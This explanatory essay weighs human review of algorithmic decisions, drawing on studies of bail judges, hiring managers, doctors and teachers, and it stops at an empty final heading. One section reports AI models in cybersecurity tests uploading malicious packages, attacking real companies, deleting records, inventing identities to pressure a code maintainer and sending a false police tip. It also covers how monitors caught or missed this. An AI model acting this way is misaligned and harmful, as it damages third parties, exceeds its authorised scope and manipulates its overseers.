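Bail judges' overrides are easier to assess than most because the judges have a narrow task. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the eastern United States where judges must by law release most defendants while limiting how many miss court or are rearrested before trial. A program scores each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention, but the judge can overrule the recommendation for any reason.

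The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the program's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

The researchers compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate, because lenient judges release riskier people and a plain count of released defendants who got into trouble would be unfair to them. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested had she instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved, but the court assigned cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

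On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

These figures depend on how well the researchers estimated the behaviour of detained defendants. Without using the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program. However, they tried several estimation methods and got similar results.

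The remaining 10% of judges did better than the program, so some people can recognise when an exceptional fact justifies overruling it. They overruled the program about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the program ignored. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

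The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which one defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they detained more of the other low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

A judge would find it hard to tell whether she belonged to the successful 10%. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Nearly all of the administrative law judges in New York placed themselves in the top half of their group, so most bail judges might well believe that they were among the successful 10%. But Angelova and colleagues did not ask the bail judges to rate themselves, so the study does not show that overconfidence caused the bad overrides.

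### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined a similar choice at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

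The main measure of success was how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms had to pay for training. At the same location, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

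The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise. In the firms that measured output, exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either.

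Unlike the bail study, which compares judges with the program, this study compares managers with each other. It shows that managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but not that making none is best. Managers may also have made exceptions for reasons other than confidence in their own judgement, such as wanting to hire people they liked.

### Radiologists and other human–AI teams

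In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but contextual information did.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, as people who overrate their own judgement would. They also treated the two as independent evidence. The same shadow on a scan can mislead both a radiologist and a program, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had examined different evidence. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help.

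A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern across many tasks. *RareLens* (2026) reports that people working with AI were on average less accurate than whichever of the two was better alone, and that this tended to happen when the AI was better. When the people were better, the combination tended to beat both. This fits the arithmetic of overriding a machine, because a reviewer who is more accurate than the machine has good reason to trust herself when they disagree.

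### Doctors and AI, apart and together

Trials of AI in medicine can test whether AI improves doctors' decisions, which requires a comparison group of doctors working without AI. This is easily confused with whether doctors improve the AI's decisions, which trials can also test if they report the AI's score when it works alone.

In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared doctors using ordinary resources with doctors who received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. *RareLens* tested a system for rare diseases and counted a case as a success only if every stage was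 right.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap that doctors closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI | 13% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |

The trials scored doctors in different ways, so percentages cannot be compared across rows. In every row, doctors did better with AI than without it, and the AI did better still on its own. In Goh and colleagues' trial, chance could explain the difference between doctors with AI and doctors without it.

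Doctors in the kidney trial lost accuracy mostly by keeping wrong answers after GPT-5 suggested right ones. Those in the AI group listed up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. In the 178 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctors switched to a right answer in 85 and stayed wrong in 93. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after they saw a bad suggestion. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual doctors likewise corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes after getting AI advice.

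Doctors might keep a wrong answer because they overrate themselves, but a modest doctor might keep one too. She has little reason to switch if she doesn't know how often GPT-5 is right and its suggestion doesn't seem to fit the patient. The trial did find that doctors who had seen the AI's suggestions were slightly more confident than those who worked without it.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a trial in which 101 American doctors made safer decisions with AI than with conventional resources, although some of those who had access to AI never consulted it. Training might help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with its help, while those without AI scored 42.6%.

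AI can also do better than doctors when it has to choose which tests to order. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) covers a simulation study in which Microsoft's system made more accurate diagnoses than general doctors and chose tests with lower estimated costs.

All of these results come from written or simulated cases, in which somebody has already collected the relevant facts and there is usually one right diagnosis. Real patients forget symptoms, have several illnesses at once and may need examining. A doctor might notice a decisive fact, such as a broken leg, that nobody has entered into the computer. The trials show that doctors tend to lower the AI's accuracy when both see the same information, but not how much a doctor adds by gathering information the AI would lack.

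### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Reviewers can also fail by changing too little. Approving everything leaves the machine's errors uncorrected, and automation bias can add new ones by leading people to abandon their own correct answers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to replace 23 right answers with wrong ones.

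Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

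Training in AI does not prevent doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%, while those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice scored 84.9%. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

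A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI has not necessarily copied it out of automation bias, because some cases would mislead the doctor anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by also running the AI in the background for doctors who could not see it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

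#### Teachers who distrusted AI and followed it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked Greek teachers (1,339 of them, according to Silicon Canals) to set the final mark for a piece of student work that had supposedly been marked already. The existing mark was always five out of ten, but a checklist on the screen showed that the work deserved eight in one version and two in the other. The researchers told some teachers that the five came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague.

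When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up on average 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the teachers rated AI less fair, less competent and less accountable than a human colleague, and that most did not want to use it. But they seem to have taken a harsh mark as a sign of rigour. Teachers who saw the harsh mark rated the AI's ability and responsibility more highly, and these higher ratings statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* adds that younger, better qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

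#### Physicians who learned little from their own patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice from experience that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it.

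| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Useful drug: physicians' rating of its effect | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: physicians' rating of its effect | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels both in choosing whom to treat and in judging how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, this may have been reasonable. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with the first label, of whom about 19 would have recovered, and about 17 with the second, of whom about 12 would have recovered. These numbers are too small to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points, so a physician who assumed that somebody had tested the AI had little reason to reject its labels. Vinas and colleagues accept that they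 cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference.

The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician saw about 24 of 35 treated patients recover, and about 18 of 25 untreated ones. This was enough evidence to conclude that the drug did not work nearly as well as the physicians said. However, the mistake may have little to do with AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would recover anyway. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that were not described as coming from AI.

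#### Checking data that an AI had extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written these figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and they contained four wrong figures and three right ones.

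Some participants only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

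The participants caught 82% of spelling errors and mistyped digits, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Reviewers like these are much more useful for catching slips than misunderstandings.

Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. The researchers measured attitudes for only 1,230 people and did not assign those attitudes at random. The result also depends on how bad the suggestions were. Approving all of them would have given an accuracy of only 43%, so being suspicious helped.

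The same suspicion could have been harmful if the machine had been more accurate. One of the three correct figures, for BlackBerry, looked wrong to people who did not know the accounting rules, and 79% of participants rejected it. Participants must therefore have rejected at least a quarter of the correct figures they saw. If they did the same with a machine that erred only 5% of the time, their final decisions would be wrong about 25% of the time, even if they caught every mistake it made. They might become less suspicious of a machine that was nearly always right, but then they would probably miss more of its errors.

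### How one person can make both mistakes

A reviewer's high opinion of herself affects what she does when she disagrees with the machine, but it does not cause the disagreement. If she hasn't formed her own view of a case, she has none to defend against the machine's.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 90% of them right. A reviewer has a firm opinion on 200 of them and always follows it, although it is right only 80% of the time. She approves the machine's answer in the other 800 without much thought.

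| Cases | Machine's errors alone | Errors after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 200 where she has a firm opinion | 20 | 40 |
| 800 where she does not | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

She overrates herself in the first group, where she doubles the number of errors, and shows automation bias in the second, where she catches none. If her employer persuaded her to be more modest, she would stop adding errors to the 200 cases in the first group but would still miss the 80 errors in the second.

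A reviewer may not realise that she defers to the machine. After reading its report that a scan shows a tumour, she looks for one, sees something that fits, and concludes that she would have found it herself. Approving the machine's answer then does not lower her opinion of her own judgement. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the bias blind spot.

People's stated opinions of a machine are a poor predictor of whether they will follow it, as the Greek teachers showed. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. It contrasts these participants with 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgment in a study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists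 were specialists judging skin images, so they probably had firmer opinions to begin with.

### What makes each mistake more likely

Reviewers are more likely to overrule a machine too often when they have formed their own opinion first, or when they have facts that the machine lacks and cannot tell which of those facts matter. Dietvorst and colleagues found that recently seeing the machine make a mistake also makes this more likely. The job itself may contribute too. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are responsible for a decision need to feel that they have contributed something, and that simply approving the machine's answer feels wrong even when it would be best.

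People are more likely to defer to a machine when they see its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher, Xu, whose team found that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before thinking for themselves. Deferring does little harm if the machine is usually right, so showing its answer first does not always make decisions worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 85% in one order and 82% in the other.

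Inexperience also favours deference, as with the radiologists, and so does extra work, as with the people checking emissions data.

Fear of blame can also affect how people respond to a machine's advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a program's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change a judge's risk of being blamed, since a judge who releases a defendant on a program's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits a crime.

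Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The judges' confidence in their own judgement is unlikely to have fallen and recovered within a few weeks, so they probably deferred because overruling the program had become riskier for their careers.

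## Whether the bias gives a reason to keep humans in the loop

Human reviewers often make a machine's decisions worse, either by overruling it too often or by approving its mistakes. Many rules still require human review. If people support those rules partly because they overrate human judgement, their support may be weak evidence that the rules work.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument weakens a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. Applied to human control, it goes like this:

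1. People overrate human decisions, above all their own.
2. They favour human control partly for this reason.
3. Overrating human decisions would lead them to favour human control whether or not it gave better results.
4. So the fact that people favour human control is weak evidence that it gives better results.

Suppose a hospital manager thinks human control is equally likely to make diagnoses better or worse, and then learns that a senior doctor favours it. If the doctor would favour it 80% of the time when it was better and 20% of the time when it was worse, her opinion should raise the manager's estimate from 50% to 80%:

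0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

But suppose she overrates human judgement so much that she would favour human control 70% of the time even when it was worse. Then her opinion should raise the estimate only slightly:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

Asking a hundred more doctors would help less than it seems, because people who share a bias tend to be wrong together.

The second premise is the least certain. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their own forecasts were less likely to choose a model's forecasts. But when Shariff and colleagues lowered drivers' opinions of themselves, the drivers still demanded almost as much safety from self-driving cars. Self-flattery may therefore explain only a small part of the support for human control.

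Andrew Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, makes a stronger version of the argument in *Robophobia*. He considers seven explanations for people's reluctance to let machines decide, including overconfidence in human abilities, fear of the unknown, fear of losing control and fear of losing jobs. He thinks none of them justifies accepting worse decisions. If he is right, it hardly matters how much of the reluctance comes from overconfidence.

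Woods mainly objects that people ask whether a machine makes mistakes, when they should ask whether it makes more than the alternative. In 2018 Reuters reported that a hiring algorithm developed at Amazon favoured men for engineering jobs. Amazon dropped it and kept its human recruiters. Woods points out that none of the articles expressing alarm gave evidence that the algorithm was worse than the recruiters. He sees a similar double standard when critics insist that algorithms be explainable, since judges regularly issue orders without giving reasons.

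Woods also rejects the idea that preferring humans is just a matter of taste. A patient who chooses a warm but less accurate surgeon takes most of the risk himself, but a man who insists on driving because he overrates his driving also puts other people at risk. Woods therefore suggests reversing the usual burden of proof, so that a machine would do a job unless somebody could show that a human would do it better. For some decisions, he would consider banning humans from the loop.

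Some of Woods's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites Tesla's report of one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its driver-assistance software on, compared with one every 492,000 miles for American cars overall. He concedes that a fairer comparison would use new cars of similar value. Drivers also tend to use the software on motorways, where crashes are rarer. And because they are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, the Tesla figure can't show that removing the human would be safer. Waymo's record is better evidence for Woods because its cars operate without a driver.

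Ben Green of the University of Michigan is just as sceptical of human oversight but much less keen on algorithms. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and identifies two flaws. People mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and because the policies assume that they can, governments feel free to use faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency that would hesitate to let a doubtful program decide who gets benefits may go ahead if a caseworker has to approve each decision.

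Oversight also fails for reasons other than self-flattery. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* that Green has observed that overseers often have many cases and little time. Even a modest reviewer will miss mistakes if she has two minutes for each file.

Woods and Green draw almost opposite conclusions from the failures of human oversight. Woods would let good machines decide alone more often. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Distrust of human reviewers is therefore a reason to let a machine decide alone only if the machine is good enough without them.

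### Where the argument stops

The debunking argument is about how much evidence people's support provides for keeping humans in the loop, and a policy can work well even if its supporters have bad reasons for it. For example, a surgeon might insist that nurses count the swabs after every operation because he thinks nurses are careless, and the count will still find the swabs that he himself leaves in patients.

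To conclude that human control is a mistake, one also has to show that no better evidence supports it. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a program on bail decisions in one city and found that most judges did worse. Nobody has made an equally careful comparison for most of the decisions that people want humans to control.

Support for machines can be doubted for similar reasons. A company that sells an algorithm has a financial reason to think well of it, and Woods accepts that this is a good reason to be wary. If a bias makes enthusiasm for human control weak evidence, a sales target should also make a salesman's enthusiasm for automation weak evidence. Reviewers who approve a machine's mistakes may also say in a survey that the machine works well.

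The bias itself might give one reason for human control. Woods discusses the legal scholar Tim Wu, who predicts that having a human make major legal decisions may become a basic sign of fairness. If people are less willing to obey a court they think unfair, the court has a practical reason to keep human judges even if the public is wrong about machines. Woods regards this preference for human judges as part of the problem. The reason would also weaken if people judge algorithms less harshly once algorithms are the norm, as Tariq and colleagues' experiment suggests.

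### Someone to answer for the decision

Several arguments for human control do not assume that people are more accurate than machines. The most familiar is that somebody should be responsible for a decision. A higher court can ask a judge to explain why she refused bail and can overrule her if the explanation is poor, but nobody can usefully reprimand a program.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgement. In their view, an operator who never looks at the evidence against the machine's answer is careless, while one who sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway gives up her own judgement to something she treats as a higher authority. They consider this deference wrong partly because it interferes with her ability to act as an independent person.

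A defendant might reply that he would rather have an accurate decision than a thoughtful one. If a judge exercises her own judgement and wrongly sends him to jail, her effort is little comfort. The duty is easier to defend when the judge has information the machine lacks, because then her judgement might help him.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

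A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits this description in part. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian while the woman employed to supervise it was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable but charged the supervisor, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators agreed that she should have been watching the road, but they also blamed Uber for doing too little to manage the known risk that people who supervise an automated car will stop paying attention. The supervisor was partly at fault, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but only she faced criminal charges.

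Green thinks oversight policies make it easier to shift blame in this way. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software's result was supposed to be only a lead for human investigators, so officials could blame the investigators for the arrest rather than the decision to use the software.

Accountability does not require a person to be involved in every decision. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but the company can still be held responsible for their crashes. Naming a reviewer adds accountability only if she has the time, information and authority to change the result. Otherwise, responsibility would fall more fairly on the organisation that chose the machine.

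### The right to contest a decision

When a machine refuses someone a loan or a university place, that person may want to say that it got the facts wrong. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person affected has the chance to understand, question and reshape the decision. A reviewer may spend ten minutes carefully checking an application without the applicant ever learning that a person reviewed it.

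This is a reason to offer a human hearing to people who ask for one, which is different from having a human approve every decision beforehand. A hearing also brings in new information. For example, an applicant can explain that he missed three payments because he was in hospital, which the form had no space for. A reviewer who read only the form would have the same information as the machine.

Woods would answer, correctly, that people also explain their decisions badly and sometimes dishonestly. That is a reason to give people a better way to challenge human decisions, but it doesn't justify taking away their chance to challenge the machine's.

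Because of the holier-than-thou bias, the person who made a decision is a poor choice to hear an appeal against it. A loan officer, for example, may think it more likely that the applicant is merely complaining than that she made a mistake.

### The same mistake in every copy

A program used in many places repeats its mistakes in all of them. Woods, who generally favours algorithms, accepts that one bad algorithm making millions of decisions will do more damage than one bad human.

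The damage can be greater even if the program is no less accurate than the people it replaces. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and that a good applicant applies to all five. If five managers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject her is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03%

If all five employers use the same program and it gives them the same answer, a good applicant has a 20% chance of being rejected by all of them, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged. Real managers share some prejudices, so their errors are not fully independent, and the true difference between separate managers and a shared program is smaller.

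On the other hand, a repeated error is easier to find and correct. Suppose that a fault affects 5% of a program's decisions. If auditors carefully check 100 decisions chosen at random, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will contain the fault, and the developer can then fix every copy of the program at once. This favours checking a sample thoroughly over looking quickly at every case, since a reviewer who approves each decision in a few seconds may repeatedly miss the same fault.

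### Unfamiliar conditions

A machine that performs well in tests may perform badly in conditions that nobody tested. Woods retells the best-known example, from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because of what he later called a funny feeling in his gut.

Woods thinks the Petrov story is only an anecdote, which people remember because it confirms their fear of losing control. In other anecdotes, people failed to correct a machine's error. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The crews followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

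Two stories cannot show how often people do better than machines in unusual conditions, but they suggest that a human safeguard depends on the person's willingness to doubt the machine at the right moment. Even a small chance of having someone like Petrov on duty is worth a lot where a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but much less where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

### Harmful behaviour that accuracy scores miss

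A machine can also do what its operators asked, and score well, while causing harm that nobody measured. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, described four such incidents in a September 2026 assessment. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve secret information. Testers told the models they had no internet access, but the testers' software was misconfigured and the models could reach the real internet.

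One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model then used to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted records.

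According to Anthropic, the models never pursued any goal beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. A test that recorded only whether a model found the secret could therefore have counted a break-in at a real company as a success. Anthropic's checks before release looked for bad behaviour as well as ability, but had not revealed anything this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that gave mixed signs of whether the target was real.

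Anthropic later built a simulated test with those features and ran it 150 times for each model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company warns against taking these rates literally, because it designed the test to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the test was a simulation.

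These incidents are a good reason to examine what machines do as well as how they score, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each action. The test runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a person watching one might well have stopped paying attention. Anthropic found that its newer automatic monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended.

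People could not have found the incidents without machines either. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. At one minute each, a person working full time would need about 4,000 years to read them all. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced the number to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

A model can also try to manipulate a human reviewer. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute investigated with Anthropic. In July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge of the project into approving it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0%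 to 13% for three other models.

Ordinary safeguards can deal with some minor harms. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that a Claude model practising on random web pages sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic learned about it only by going through old test records.

### Whether the bias supports review by someone else

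People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. This might seem to be a reason for humans to review machines' decisions, since people are good at criticising judgements that aren't their own.

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge tested whether people see more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. Participants made decisions, such as rating rental listings, that irrelevant facts like a person's race could influence. They then judged the bias in their own decisions and in those of an algorithm trained on them. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when these were identical to their own and the researchers paid them to answer honestly.

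The participants were also more likely to correct bias in decisions they thought were the algorithm's than in decisions they knew were their own. Those with the largest bias blind spots showed the biggest difference between how they judged the algorithm and how they judged themselves. An employer could use this to improve hiring by training a simple model on a manager's past choices and asking her to criticise the model. She might admit that the model undervalues older applicants, though she would never say that about herself.

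This is good evidence that people should not be the only judges of their own decisions. But the participants saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so whether the decisions were their own mattered more than whether a machine had made them. The finding therefore supports having managers review each other's decisions as much as having them review a machine's.

People who see more bias may also overestimate it. In the experiments on cheating, students expected far more dishonesty from their peers than their peers showed. A reviewer who is too suspicious of a machine will overrule many correct decisions. Each override is then her own decision, which she is badly placed to judge, so someone else should check it.

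#### Developers judging their own systems

AI developers have the same problem when they decide whether their own systems are safe. They know the systems best, but they chose how to build them and they profit from selling them.

Anthropic's changing explanation of the incidents illustrates why a second look helps. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was slanted towards whatever let them continue the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their account.

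Anthropic also changed its mind about how it had trained Mythos 5. It had produced two versions, one with extra training meant to teach the model to respect limits. It released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on behavioural tests. Anthropic now says that leaving out the extra training was a mistake made with imperfect information.

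Neither episode proves that the staff overrated their own judgement. The difference between the two versions was within the range Anthropic had previously seen from chance, and the July report was written in a hurry. Anthropic also found and published both mistakes itself. But overconfidence in its own model could have produced the same result, so outsiders should check.

The prospect of an outside check had already helped Anthropic find a fourth incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of tests in which models had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the incident among the missing tests. METR then agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with permission to question employees about confidential matters. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI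 Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as its own employees.

This arrangement is more independent than an internal review, but METR works under an agreement with the company it is investigating. A developer that disliked a reviewer's findings could decline to sign another agreement, whereas an appeal court judge does not need the trial judge's permission to hear a case.

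### A human reviewer or a second machine

If the main requirement is that the reviewer did not make the decision, a second machine might be able to review it in place of a human. Two of Anthropic's findings suggest that this can work, provided the second machine does not see the first machine's justification.

During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same pieces of evidence, one at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the attack. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They were the same model, so the difference must have come from what the original copy had already written and done.

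In the other experiment, Anthropic gave a record of the attack to an automatic monitor designed to catch dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it included only the actions and their results.

A human reviewer might also benefit from forming a judgment before seeing information that could bias it. Fingerprint examiners can avoid being influenced by a suspect's confession by comparing the prints before they hear about it. Similarly, a doctor could write down her own diagnosis before reading the machine's explanation of its answer.

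The best argument for a human reviewer is that she may make different mistakes from the machine. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, 40 of them random slips and 60 caused by a flaw in its training data. A second machine trained on the same data catches 36 of the slips and none of the other errors. A human catches half of each kind, or 50 in total.

| Reviewer | Slips caught | Errors from the flawed data caught | Total |
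|---|---|---|---|
| Second machine | 36 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 36 |
| Human | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 |
| Second machine, then human | 38 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 68 |

In this example the human catches more errors than the machine, although she is worse at spotting slips, and using both works best. With different numbers, she could easily do worse. Beck and colleagues' volunteers caught most of the slips in emissions data but fewer than a third of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. A second machine from another developer, trained on different data, might also catch some of the 60.

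The holier-than-thou bias is a reason to separate the reviewer from the decider. That reason applies equally when a human decides and a machine reviews, so the bias does not settle whether to keep humans in the loop. A hospital that has radiologists check its scanning software for this reason should also let the software check its radiologists.

### What the law requires

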